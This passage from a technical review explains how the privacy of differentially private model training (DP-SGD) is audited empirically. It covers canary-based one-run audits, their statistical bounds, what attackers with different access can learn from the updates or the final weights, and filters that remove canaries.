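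A direct measurement can also fall below an extrapolated total. Annamalai and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best audits of a whole DP-SGD run that used a single training run had reached about 4.5 for a proven epsilon of 8, even with inserted gradients and access to every update. Nasr and colleagues' fitted figures for the same proven value are 5.80 and 7.09. They measured steps, where evidence is plentiful, and relied on the accountant for the rest, so their higher figures don't mean that they found more leakage in a finished run.

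### Why a gap per step is not a gap in the total

Papers often summarise an audit as a ratio, such as "4 to 5 times lower than the proven bound", but a ratio measured for one round may not apply to the total. CANIFE's ratio on CelebA was 4 to 5 for a round and more than 8 for the run. A simple calculation shows why the two ratios can differ.

Suppose the audited step has half the μ that the proof allows, which is equivalent to doubling the noise. The table applies the central limit formula, μ = q√T · √(e^(1/σ²) − 1), to the running example's q and number of steps, first with σ = 4 and then with σ = 0.5.

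| σ | μ of one step, record certain to be in the batch | ε of that step | Total μ | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.254 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.43 | 0.125 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10.0 | 7.3 | about 57 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 | 1.3 | about 6 |

At σ = 4, halving the step's μ halves the total μ, and the step's epsilon and the total epsilon each fall by a factor of a little over 2. At σ = 0.5, the same halving cuts the total μ by a factor of about 5.6, the step's epsilon by a factor of 2.3, and the total epsilon by a factor of more than 9.

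The difference comes from the exponential, which hardly matters when σ is large but dominates when σ is small. At small σ, most of the total comes from the rare batches that contain the record and reveal it, and doubling the noise makes those batches far less revealing. The formula is rough at σ = 0.5, so only the direction of the effect is reliable there, not the exact factor.

The per-round ratio can be a poor estimate of the ratio of totals, and vice versa. Applying CANIFE's per-round ratio to the proven total of 50 would give a total between 10 and 12, about twice the accountant's figure. Applying the ratio of totals to each round would suggest a leak 8 times smaller than the proven bound, but the audit found a factor of 4 to 5. To compare totals, an auditor has to run the accountant twice, once with the proven noise multiplier and once with the measured one, using the same q, number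 of steps and δ.

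## What a canary measures when the model is trained once

The conversions in the previous section measure single steps, and an accountant must then combine the steps into a total. An auditor who attacks whole training runs needs no accountant, but usually gets only one guess from each run. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, get thousands of guesses from a single run by planting thousands of canaries in it. This gives a lower bound on the total epsilon, though the bound is often low.

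### Coin flips and a binomial bound

The audit has five steps.

1. Prepare m canaries and flip a fair coin for each one. Add the canaries whose coins land heads to the ordinary training data.
2. Train the model once.
3. Give each canary a score that tends to be higher if the canary was in the data.
4. Guess "present" for the highest scores and "absent" for the lowest. Abstain on the rest.
5. Count the right guesses.

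Auditors had attacked many records in one run before, but nobody had proved that the results gave a valid bound, because guesses about the same model aren't independent. Treating all the canaries as one large change to the dataset doesn't help, because the permitted epsilon then grows in proportion to the number of canaries and the audit could never contradict a claim. Steinke and colleagues instead use the independence of the coin flips that decide which canaries are included.

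Take δ = 0 and look at one canary. Before training, the probability that its coin landed heads is one half. Now suppose the attacker sees the output of training and also learns how all the previous coins landed. The output can still shift the odds on this coin by a factor of at most e^ε, so a guess about it is right with probability at most

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

This holds regardless of how the previous coins landed. So for any v, the auditor is no more likely to get at least v of r guesses right than a coin that lands heads with probability p is to give at least v heads in r tosses. If the auditor gets v guesses right, it reports the largest ε for which such a coin would give at least v heads with a probability of at most 5 percent.

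A mechanism that answers yes or no separately for each canary, and is right with probability p, meets this bound exactly. At ε = 4 it is right 98.2 percent of the time, and 10,000 guesses with that success rate give a certified epsilon of 3.87.

The auditor finds the detection ceiling by taking the case in which every guess is right and solving p^r = 0.05. The ceilings below are for δ = 0 and 95 percent confidence.

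| Canaries, all guessed right | Largest ε the audit can report |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 5,000 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 |

These values are close to the maximums of 3.3 and 5.6 that an auditor could report after training 100 or 1,000 models with the canary and the same number without it, but they require training only one model.

The proof depends on the coin flips, so it doesn't cover a model already trained on a fixed dataset. Records in that dataset may differ systematically from records outside it, and an attack could succeed by detecting that difference. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) extends the method to such models by correcting the estimate for the difference.

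### A step's score, a canary's total and the audit's bound

When the auditor can see every update, Steinke and colleagues score a canary by taking the dot product of its clipped gradient with each update and summing over the run. Their strongest canaries are Dirac gradients, each nonzero in a single entry that no other canary uses.

In the running example, a canary whose coin landed heads enters about 100 of the 10,000 batches. Its summed score has a mean of 100, compared with 0 for an excluded canary. The noise in both sums has a standard deviation of 4 × √10,000 = 400, so the means are 0.25 standard deviations apart. A single step that is certain to contain the canary also has a μ of 0.25, but the two values match only because q√T is 1 in this example.

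| Figure | Running example | Same settings, 40,000 steps | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ of one step's score, canary certain to be in the batch | 0.25 | 0.25 | one step |
| μ of a canary's summed score | 0.25 | 0.50 | the whole run |
| Bound from all the canaries | depends on their number | depends on their number | the whole run, at a stated confidence |

The summed score already includes the effects of sampling and composition. An auditor who entered its μ into an accountant with q = 0.01 and 10,000 steps would count both twice. The μ of the plain sum is slightly below the proven 0.254, because the best test of a sampled step gives high scores extra weight.

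An experiment by Steinke and colleagues supports reading the sum as an end-to-end measurement. They audited runs of 1, 100, 500 and 1,000 steps, adding more noise to the longer runs to keep the total epsilon the same, and the bounds hardly changed.

A single canary's sum is one draw from one of two overlapping bell curves, so it provides almost no evidence by itself. Many canaries together provide the evidence, and the amount of evidence limits the bound.

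### The running example with 1,000 canaries

Suppose the auditor in the running example plants 1,000 Dirac canaries in separate entries of the gradient. The noise in different entries is independent, so the guesses are too. With the best attack on the whole run, the auditor guesses about 55 percent of the coins correctly, or about 550 of 1,000.

After allowing for chance, an auditor with 550 right guesses can conclude that the true success rate is at least about 52.5 percent. The simple bound then gives an epsilon of log(0.525/0.475) ≈ 0.10, compared with a total epsilon of 0.94. The auditor can get a higher estimate by assuming that the scores are Gaussian. With the threshold halfway between the two centres, the success rate is Φ(μ/2), so 52.5 percent corresponds to μ = 0.125 and an epsilon of about 0.43.

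The simple bound improves if the auditor abstains on all but the 200 canaries with the most extreme scores, where its guesses will typically be right about 61 percent of the time. Using all the scores as numbers, instead of converting them to guesses, improves the Gaussian calculation. The table gives the typical results.

| What the auditor does with 1,000 canaries | Certified total ε |
|---|---|
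| Guesses on all of them, simple bound | 0.10 |
| Guesses on the 200 most extreme scores, simple bound | 0.20 |
| Guesses on all of them, Gaussian curve | 0.43 |
| Compares the average scores of the two groups, Gaussian curve, σ known | 0.52 |

More canaries would only partly reduce the shortfall. Using the Gaussian curve, an auditor can certify an epsilon of about 0.78 from 10,000 guesses, and the figure keeps rising towards the true total as guesses are added. The simple bound without abstentions cannot exceed log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20, however many canaries the auditor plants, because it must allow for a mechanism that always answers with the same reliability.

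All of these figures come from the same training run, and the calculation assumes the best possible attack against a mechanism whose epsilon is known. The whole gap between 0.10 and 0.94 is therefore statistical. An auditor who got 0.10 could not conclude from it that the model leaks less than its proven bound.

### What delta does to the simple bound

Steinke and colleagues show the same shortfall in a larger example. They add Gaussian noise to 100,000 values, one per canary, with μ = 1 for each. The exact epsilon is 4.38 at δ = 0.00001. The best result from their own bound was 2.675, based on 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510, with abstentions on all the other canaries.

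Delta is much of the reason. For δ > 0, the proof has to allow for an algorithm that behaves well in most runs but, in one run out of 20, leaks a great deal about many canaries at once. At 95 percent confidence the auditor can't rule out having hit that one run. In it, the share of right guesses can rise by as much as

mδ / (0.05 × r),

where m counts all the canaries, including those on which the auditor abstains. In the example this is 100,000 × 0.00001 / (0.05 × 1,510), or 1.3 percentage points. Fewer than 5 percent of the guesses were wrong, so that allowance is large enough to lower the bound. With 1,000 canaries and no abstentions the effect is slight.

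DP-SGD is unlikely to behave like this algorithm, but Steinke and colleagues see no obvious general way to rule that out. They consider their theorem nearly as tight as possible for an auditor who knows only ε and δ.

On CIFAR-10 they planted 5,000 Dirac canaries in one run and obtained lower bounds on epsilon of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for proven epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At a proven epsilon of 8, the model classified 76 percent of the images correctly, compared with 78 percent without the canaries. They acknowledge that trying several numbers of guesses and reporting the best result weakens the stated confidence.

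### Average canaries and worst canaries

Differential privacy limits what an attacker who knows every other record can learn about the most exposed record from the most revealing output. A one-run audit instead counts correct guesses across many canaries in one output, and the auditor doesn't know which of the other canaries were included. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that these differences fully account for the gap between the true epsilon and the best possible one-run audit. They work with δ = 0 and expect the same limits to matter when δ is small. For each difference, there is an example where the algorithm has no finite epsilon but the audit detects almost no leakage.

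- An algorithm picks one record at random and publishes it. The auditor learns everything about one canary and nothing about the others, so the share of right guesses falls towards one half as the number of guesses grows.
- An algorithm publishes its entire input with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. The best possible expected share of right guesses is 1/2 + p/2, or 50.5 percent if p is 1 percent. Any audit that uses only a few runs has this problem.
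- An algorithm publishes only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. An attacker who knew all the other coins could work out the last one exactly. The auditor knows none of them, so with more than two canaries every guess is a coin toss.

Averaging over canaries can hide the worst case. Suppose a training method completely exposes 10 of 1,000 canaries and reveals nothing about the rest. An auditor who guesses on all of them gets about 505 right, which is indistinguishable from chance, so the lower bound on epsilon is zero. If the scores show which canaries are exposed, the auditor can guess on only those 10 and get them all right. But ten correct guesses can certify an epsilon of only about 1.05, even though those 10 records have no protection.

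Keinan and colleagues also work out when these limits disappear. With abstentions allowed, the bound approaches the true epsilon if and only if the number of canaries whose leakage comes close to that epsilon grows without limit. Algorithms that process each record separately meet this condition. For an algorithm that releases only a count of records, the best possible success rate approaches one half. Training falls between these cases. It adds many gradients, as a count adds records, but in a large model those gradients can point in nearly unrelated directions.

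### Canaries that interfere with one another

Dirac canaries in separate entries don't affect one another's scores, which makes them well suited to a one-run audit. There can be at most one such canary per parameter, which matters only for small models. To test whether sharing entries would help small models, Keinan and colleagues simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 parameters, 100 steps, a sampling rate of 0.1 and a proven epsilon of 2. The average bound was 0.49 with one canary per entry and 0.62 with eight, because a larger pool contains more extreme scores. Beyond a certain number per entry, interference outweighed the gain.

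They also propose telling the auditor, after each guess, how that canary's coin landed. The auditor can then subtract the canary's contribution before guessing about the next canary in the same entry, and the bound remains valid. In a simplified test with one step and no sampling, the ordinary audit got worse with more than five canaries per entry, while the adaptive audit, which uses this feedback, kept improving.

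Interference is harder to avoid when the canaries are images. If two canaries are similar, training on one also lowers the model's error on the other, so an excluded canary can look as if it had been included. *Detectability without Interference* defines interference by how much a canary's effect on its own score varies with which other canaries are in the data. Its method starts from training images that strongly affect their own scores and barely affect one another's. It then alters these images, using a penalty that pushes the model's internal representations of any two canaries towards right angles.

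On CIFAR-10, this penalty cut interference to about a tenth. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the attack detected 31 percent of the canaries included in training, up from 11 percent. It detected 5 percent of random training images, the same as guessing, and 22 percent of images with wrong labels. These detection rates come from models trained with ordinary safeguards against memorisation. In a separate test on privately trained models, the new canaries did about as well as those from an earlier, far slower method. The paper concludes that auditing a final model from one run remains weaker than auditing many runs.

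### Auditing the whole curve

A one-run audit that describes a mechanism by one (ε, δ) pair loses tightness even with better canaries, because its analysis involves events of many different probabilities and a single pair can't be tight for all of them. *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) tests a whole trade-off curve instead.

The auditor first chooses a family of curves, such as all the Gaussian ones. For each curve, the method computes how likely the observed number of correct guesses would be if the mechanism satisfied that curve. The reported epsilon comes from the most private curve that the audit fails to reject. The dependence between guesses again makes this difficult. Mahloujifar and colleagues bound the probability of exactly i correct guesses in terms of the probabilities of smaller numbers, and a computer calculates these bounds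 one after another.

Repeating the simple audit at many values of δ is a weaker alternative. In tests on Gaussian noise, it improved on the original bound but still fell far short of the direct method. The drawback of the direct method is that the result depends on the chosen family. For finished models, the paper suggests the Gaussian family because many researchers believe that such models behave like a Gaussian mechanism with extra noise, but nobody has proved this.

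*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with dependence between guesses differently, by proving that no auditor of a mechanism with a given curve can beat an auditor who receives each coin through its own noisy channel with that curve. The auditor can therefore calculate as if the guesses were independent. According to the paper, the tight results in the earlier *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) held only when the guesses were independent.

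Xiang and colleagues also correct the treatment of abstentions. If an auditor guesses only on the 200 most extreme scores out of 1,000, those guesses should be more accurate than average, but earlier methods treated them like any 200 guesses. In the running example, 61 percent accuracy on those 200 gives an epsilon of about 0.20 by the simple bound, but about 0.4 when compared with what the Gaussian curve predicts for the most extreme 200 of 1,000. Xiang and colleagues report tight bounds for several standard mechanisms, including the subsampled Gaussian. Their method is only a way to interpret guesses, so it can't compensate for a weak attack.

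### Adding up each canary's signal

Agrawal and colleagues drop the guesses altogether. They divide each canary's summed score by √T, and treat the results as draws from two Gaussians. In units of the clipping limit, the model is

- canary absent: mean 0, variance σ²;
- canary present: mean q√T, variance σ² + q(1 − q).

In the running example the means are 0 and 1, and both standard deviations are very close to 4. The extra variance comes from chance differences in how many batches a canary enters. The auditor estimates the means and variances from the scores, using the confidence region described earlier, because plugging in these formulas would amount to assuming the answer.

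The formulas hold exactly for the absent canaries if the other records contribute nothing to the entries the auditor reads. For the present canaries, they also need a gradient of length C at every step, which a Dirac canary has by design, and enough steps for the sum to be approximately Gaussian. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that in their experiments the Gaussian approximation is off by about 0.00000002 in the relevant part of the tail, far less than their δ of 0.00001. The confidence statement depends on the Gaussian shape, but the simple bound doesn't.

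They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 steps, batches of 4,096 and 5,000 canaries, on average half of which were included in training. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. At a proven epsilon of 8, they compared three ways of analysing the scores.

| Analysis | Lower bound on the total ε |
|---|---|
| Steinke and colleagues | 3.33 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | 4.70 |
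| Agrawal and colleagues | 6.65 |

The training and the canaries were the same in all three cases, so the differences come only from the statistical methods. Across all the proven epsilons tested, the new bounds reached between 63 and 84 percent of the proven value. With 100 canaries, the new method gave a higher bound than the other two gave with nearly 2,500. All three were fairly stable beyond 1,000 canaries, so planting more would not have closed the gap for the older methods.

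The 6.65 was measured over a whole run, and it falls within the range of 5.80 to 7.09 that Nasr and colleagues extrapolated from single steps at the same proven epsilon. This agreement gives some support to their extrapolation in this setting, where Dirac canaries and genuine random sampling meet its main assumptions.

Part of the remaining gap to 8 comes from the method itself. With these settings (σ ≈ 2.62 and q ≈ 0.082), the two Gaussians in the formulas have an epsilon of at most about 7.5, even if the auditor knows them exactly. This limit is below 8 because a plain sum isn't the best test of sampled steps and a Gaussian slightly underestimates the tail.

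This loss is larger when batches are small. At the same proven epsilon of 8, the bound fell from 6.68 with batches of 4,096 to 6.11 with 2,048 and 4.52 with 1,024. Agrawal and colleagues explain that canaries enter fewer batches, which makes the audit harder. A second cause is probably that a run with small batches needs less noise for the same proven epsilon, so more of its privacy loss comes from a few very revealing steps, and a plain sum obscures these by adding thousands of uninformative ones. A fall in audited epsilon after halving the batch size therefore does not show that privacy has improved.

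### Runs with correlated noise

Summing over the run also works for methods that correlate noise between steps, where the per-step conversion fails. DP-FTRL, for example, adds noise to running totals of the gradients. It arranges the steps as the leaves of a binary tree and releases a noisy sum for every node, so each step's gradient contributes to several releases. Other methods replace the tree with a matrix chosen to reduce the noise needed. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, the tree needed 1.75 times as much noise as the matrix for the same privacy guarantee.

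The auditor inserts each Dirac canary at one known step and combines all the releases that contain it, weighting each by how strongly the canary contributes. With 128 steps, a canary in the tree appears in eight releases, each with independent noise. Combining them puts the two centres √8 ≈ 2.8 times as far apart, relative to the noise, as one release would. Because there is no random sampling, the scores are exactly Gaussian under the same assumption about the other records.

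Agrawal and colleagues ran this audit with 5,000 canaries on a small CIFAR-10 classifier trained for a single pass. They compared it with the auditor of Andrew and colleagues, which was designed for randomly chosen canary clients in federated learning. In this comparison, that auditor uses only each canary's largest single-step score. Across all their experiments, including those on DP-SGD, Agrawal and colleagues report bounds up to twice as high as those of existing one-run methods.

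## What the attacker sees: every step or only the final model

The strongest one-run audits in the previous section use every noisy update of the training run. The proven epsilon covers an attacker with this access, but most attackers see only the finished model's weights or its answers to their queries. An audit of the finished model usually gives a much smaller epsilon than an audit of the training steps, and both figures can be correct because they assume attackers with different access.

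An attacker who sees every update also has the final model and can run any attack on it. The final model's epsilon therefore can't exceed that of the whole sequence of updates, and the proven total is an upper bound on both. A low estimate from an audit of the final model can mean that hiding the steps reduced the leakage or, as in any audit, that the attack was weak.

### What the attacker can insert and what they can see

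A gradient canary is a gradient, such as the Dirac gradient, that the attacker inserts directly into a step. An input canary is a record, such as a mislabelled photograph, from which the training code computes a gradient in the usual way. An attacker has less control over an input canary, because its gradient changes as the model learns and may be shorter than the clipping limit.

Attackers also differ in what they can observe. Some see the noisy sum from every step. Others have only the final weights, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does. An attacker with query access can only send inputs to the finished model and read its outputs.

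The table gives a plausible attacker for each combination.

| | Sees every update | Sees only the final weights | Can only send queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inserts gradients** | The attacker in the proof, or a hostile device in federated learning | The same device, if the server hides the intermediate models | The same device, if the model is also behind a paid service |
| **Inserts a record** | A device owner who can change their data but not the software | Someone who contributes data to a downloadable model | Someone who contributes data to a model behind a paid service |

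*Beyond Membership* (2025) uses "white-box" for attackers who see the intermediate models, "hidden-state" for those who see only the final model but can interfere with the steps, and "black-box" for those who plant a record at the start and test the final model on it. Modi and colleagues point out that the literature uses "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently, so an auditor does better to state separately what the attacker can see and what the attacker can interfere with.

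Andrew and colleagues argue that there are two realistic cases in which an attacker sees only the final model. In the first, a company holds all the data on its own servers and publishes only the result. In the second, people's devices train the model, but secure hardware prevents them from reading it. Without such hardware, an attacker who controls several devices could collect some or all of the intermediate models.

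### Images planted in the training data

Nasr and colleagues audited finished models with a proven epsilon of 8. They trained 1,000 models with a blank or mislabelled image in the data and 1,000 without it. They scored each model by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigned to that image's label. On CIFAR-10, the lower bound on epsilon for their largest network was about 1.6. The totals they extrapolated from single steps of the same kind of network were between 5.8 and 7.1.

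The bounds were significantly lower for a smaller network and for a dataset of shopping records. For random pixels with random labels, the final-model audit found no leakage, although the step audit did as well there as on real data. The finished model's response to an image depends on what it has learned. Nasr and colleagues noticed that the network with the highest bound was also the only one with a test accuracy above 70 percent.

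Muthu Selva Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, showed that stronger attacks could close much of the gap. The proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, so they let the attacker choose those weights. An attacker could do this in practice by publishing a pretrained model that others fine-tune on private data.

They first trained a model without privacy on similar data, so that it handled ordinary records well. Those records then had short gradients, and the gradient of a blank image stood out. On MNIST, five passes of this training cut the average gradient length from 1.00 to 0.51. The table gives their lower bounds at a proven epsilon of 10.

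| Private training data | Random starting weights | Worst-case starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30,000 images | 3.41 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10, 25,000 images | 0.69 | 4.96 |
| MNIST, 1,000 images | – | 7.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | – | 6.95 |

Every batch contained all the records, so there was no random sampling. The CIFAR-10 models classified only about half the images correctly. Muthu Selva Annamalai and De Cristofaro consider it an open question whether a final-model audit can be tight for realistic training with sampled batches.

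At a proven epsilon of 1, the same attack certified a lower bound of only 0.08 on MNIST and nothing on CIFAR-10. These results are weak evidence about the leakage, because each audit used just 100 models with the canary and 100 without. With so few models, even the best possible attack would typically certify nothing at an epsilon of 1.

The larger figures are probably somewhat too high, because these auditors chose the best threshold on the same scores they used for the bound. When Muthu Selva Annamalai and De Cristofaro audited models in which only the last layer was new, the highest estimates from five repetitions exceeded the proven epsilon, at 1.37 for a proven epsilon of 1 and 4.28 for a proven epsilon of 4. They attribute this to chance. Dorseuil and colleagues recomputed the bounds of earlier audits with valid methods and found them 5 to 93 percent smaller than reported.

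Auditors can also get a tighter lower bound by using a better query. They usually measure the model's error on the canary itself, but differential privacy limits every test an attacker could run. Yoon, Jeung and No (2024), in *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios*, therefore designed a separate image on which models trained with and without the canary disagreed as much as possible. They designed it using one set of models and tested it on another. On MNIST, at a proven epsilon of 10, the lower bound rose from 4.385 to 4.914. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimised the canary images instead. These did better than earlier canaries in one-run audits when the proven epsilon was large, but the gains were inconsistent at an epsilon of 1, where the noise hides most of the signal.

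Some attackers see only text that the model has generated. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned a language model on Enron emails and 3,000 planted texts. They then trained a second model on the first one's output and tested whether it assigned higher probability to the planted texts than to 3,000 similar texts that they had left out. The test detected leakage that earlier attacks on synthetic text missed. The test also works on the original model, so an auditor can compare the risk of releasing a model with that of releasing only its text. Their main experiments used models trained without differential privacy, so those results can't be compared with a proven epsilon.

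### Gradients planted in the training steps

Gradient canaries show how much of the evidence from the steps remains in the final weights. If the learning rate is constant, each step of DP-SGD moves the parameters by the noisy sum times a constant, so the total change from the starting weights to the final weights is the sum of all the noisy sums times that constant. If the Dirac canary uses an entry that the other records barely affect, the change in that one weight reveals the canary's summed score.

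In the running example, the summed score has a μ of 0.25, so an attacker who knows the starting weights and sees only the final weights can reach an epsilon of 0.93. An attacker who sees all 10,000 updates can reach at most 0.94, so hiding the intermediate models adds almost no privacy for this canary.

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, tested an attack on real networks in which the attacker chose the whole sequence of gradients before training and afterwards compared one weight with its starting value. The attacker knew which records were in each batch, so random sampling gave no protection. On CIFAR-10 networks trained for 250 steps, with the canary in every step, the attack's lower bounds on epsilon matched the proven epsilon. They conclude that hiding the intermediate models doesn't strengthen the guarantee for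 a record that takes part in every step.

A mislabelled image did much worse in the same tests. Cebere and colleagues say this is because the image's gradient doesn't stay at the clipping limit throughout training, and because the model's error on the image is only an indirect sign of the gradients it contributed. They don't establish whether any real image could produce the gradients their own attack inserts. They point to work on "privacy backdoors", in which an attacker designs a network so that a chosen input produces gradients close to these.

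The attack also weakened when the canary entered only one step in every 5 or 25. Cebere and colleagues lengthened the runs so that the canary still entered 250 steps, which kept the proven epsilon the same. An attacker who sees every update can ignore the steps without the canary, but one who sees only the final weights can't remove the noise those steps added. If the canary enters one step in every k, the extra noise divides μ by √k, or 5 when k is 25.

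By the same calculation, hiding the intermediate models matters in the running example when the batch log is published. The log raises epsilon to about 13 for an attacker who sees every update, but the epsilon computed from the change in the canary's weight is still 0.93 for an attacker who has the log and only the final weights.

Federated training can be an extreme case. Andrew and colleagues trained a word-prediction model for 2,048 rounds on text from 341,000 users, each of whom took part in exactly one round. They added 1,000 canary users who sent random updates. To imitate an attacker who sees every update, they compared each canary with every round's update and kept the closest match. For an attacker who sees only the final model, they compared each canary with the final weights. The last column of the table is a simple calculation that compares one contribution with the combined noise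 of all 2,048 rounds, so μ = 1/(σ√2048).

| σ | Proven total ε | Estimate from all updates | Estimate from the final model | Calculated for the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 | 2.0 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The calculation ignores other users' updates and some training details, but its result is close to the final-model estimates. Most of the drop from 300 to 2 therefore seems to come from the noise added in rounds without the canary.

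The estimates come from Gaussians fitted to the scores and are not lower bounds, so one of them can exceed its proven value without exposing a fault. Proper 95 percent lower bounds from the same scores were 6.2, 5.1 and 0.4 when the attacker sees all updates, and 1.1, 0.7 and 0.3 when the attacker sees only the final model. The 6.2 is almost at 6.24, the highest value the method can detect.

In the last row, even the attacker who saw every update reached only 2.7 of the proven 30. The proof assumes the attacker knows which round the user joined, but this attacker had to search all 2,048 rounds. At that noise level, a canary raises the score in its own round by 4.3 standard deviations, while the largest of 2,048 pure-noise scores is typically about 3.4 standard deviations above average. An attacker who sees every update can therefore still miss much of the leakage if they don't know the round.

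### When hiding the steps provably helps

For convex losses, hiding the intermediate models provably protects records used early in training, an effect called privacy amplification by iteration. Suppose two runs use the same data and the same noise, except that one includes an extra record in its first step. After that step, the two models are a small distance apart. If the loss is convex and smooth, and the learning rate is small enough, a gradient step never moves them further apart. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the limit on the learning rate as 2/M, where M is the most the gradient can change per unit of distance. Meanwhile, every step adds fresh noise, which gradually hides the difference.

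With the running example's noise, a record used only in the first step has a μ of 0.25 right after that step. After 99 more steps, the accumulated noise is ten times as large and the difference the record makes to the model is no larger, so μ is at most about 0.025 and epsilon about 0.075. A record used only in the last step doesn't get this protection, because no later steps add noise.

A convex loss therefore doesn't guarantee a large gap between the proven epsilon and an audit's estimate. Training only the last layer of a classifier is a convex problem, yet Muthu Selva Annamalai and De Cristofaro's audit measured an epsilon above 8 when the proven epsilon was 10. Every record was used in each of the 25 steps, so the later steps kept adding new evidence of whether a record was in the training data.

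The argument fails for deep networks. Their losses aren't convex, so a gradient step can push two nearby models apart. Cebere and colleagues built a worst case to see how much evidence of a canary could survive. Their model has a single parameter, and the canary enters only the first step. In every later step, the other records' gradients have the largest permitted size, and their sign depends on which side of a threshold the parameter lies. The first step influences which side that is, so the later gradients preserve information about the canary.

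The outcome depended on the batch size B and the noise multiplier. The other records can move the parameter by up to C in one step, and the noise moves it by about σC/B. In tests of up to 25 steps:

- When B was large compared with σ, the lower bound matched the proven epsilon even after the later steps, so hiding the intermediate models gave no protection.
- When B was small compared with σ, the measured epsilon fell below the proven value and then levelled off above zero. With a convex loss it would have kept falling towards zero.

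With about 600 records in a batch and σ = 4, the running example is well within the large-batch case. A proof that covers every loss function therefore can't establish a smaller epsilon for such a run when its intermediate models are hidden. A proof of a smaller epsilon would have to use some property of the network or the data.

It is still unclear how much the final weights of ordinary networks leak. Cebere and colleagues think it unlikely that one real record could both produce the inserted gradient and steer the gradients of all the other records as their construction does. Existing theorems for non-convex losses assume training that confines the parameters to a bounded region or shrinks them strongly at every step, which Cebere and colleagues consider unrealistic for large networks. Heuristics can provide an estimate. According to *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based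 Membership Inference* (2025), a 2024 heuristic predicts the result of a final-model audit for models with a linear structure.

### Filtering out the canaries

The filter that Modi and colleagues add to DP-SGD makes the gap between the proven and measured epsilon much wider. It scores each record, usually by the largest entry of its gradient, and drops the highest-scoring records in each class after every epoch. Over 100 epochs, this removed 8.3 percent of the MNIST images and 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 images.

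Dropping the k highest-scoring records doesn't change the proven epsilon. A record's score depends only on that record and the current model, which is already private, so two datasets that differ by one record still differ by at most one after the filter drops the top k from each. Every later step therefore keeps its guarantee, and composition gives the same total.

They trained 200 models with each canary and 200 without it, at a proven epsilon of 10, and attacked only the finished models.

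| Canary | Dataset | Lower bound without the filter | Lower bound with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool a classifier | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Image altered to fool a classifier | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image built along the direction in which the data vary least | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Image built along the direction in which the data vary least | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |

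In separate tests with a single blank or random canary, the filter lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of 25 settings. In the remaining setting, which used a model of shopping records, accuracy fell from 87.7 to 83.1 percent. The measured epsilon rose slightly in three settings, and Modi and colleagues think the limited number of models may be the reason.

As noted earlier, the filtered training may leak less, or the audits may have a blind spot. Leakage does fall for a record that the filter drops early. In one test, the filter took about six epochs to remove a canary that was designed without regard to the filter. The running example also lasts 100 epochs, so a canary dropped after six would enter about 6 batches instead of 100. An attacker who saw every update could then reach an epsilon of about 0.2 for that canary, compared with 0.94 without the filter. The change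 in the canary's final weight would give only about 0.04.

The filter also limits what an audit can test, because it removes the outliers (canaries) that auditors plant. The proven epsilon has to cover a record that stays in the data for the whole run with a gradient of length C, and an audit no longer tests that case if the filter removes its canary after six epochs.

Modi and colleagues looked for canaries that could survive the filter. They optimised an image to avoid detection, but the filter still removed it within about 17 epochs on average. The optimised image was also easier to hide. Without the filter, it gave a lower bound of 1.96, compared with 2.45 for the original image.

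Gradient canaries did get past the filter. An attacker who knew the filter's settings inserted 500 identical gradients just below the threshold for removal, and the measured epsilon was 27.26 with or without the filter. In another attack, 500 canaries pushed the model one way and 600 weaker ones pushed it back. Without the filter, the two groups cancelled out and the measured epsilon was 4.43. The filter removed the stronger group, which exposed the weaker one and raised the measured epsilon to 27.26. These figures describe hundreds of records planted together, so they don't contradict a proven epsilon of 10 for one record. The attackers couldn't reproduce the cancelling attack with ordinary inputs because they couldn't control the length of the gradients.

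The filter therefore protects the outliers it removes, but nobody has shown that it lowers the epsilon of the most exposed remaining record. Settling this would require either a proof for the final model or an input canary that stays below the threshold and still leaves a detectable trace.

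## Faults that a single-step audit cannot find

An audit of single steps takes little compute and exposes serious mistakes in training code. It can also pass code whose total epsilon is wrong, because some faults leave each step's noisy sum correct and change only how the steps combine.

### What step audits catch

Nasr and colleagues put three bugs into DP-SGD code and audited single steps on CIFAR-10, with the canary always in the batch. The claimed epsilon was 1.27.

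- **Clipping too late.** The code averaged the batch's gradients and then clipped the average, so one record could move the result much further than the noise was meant to hide. Every auditing method detected a violation. Methods that didn't fit a Gaussian curve gave lower bounds below 10, and fitting the curve gave more than 35.
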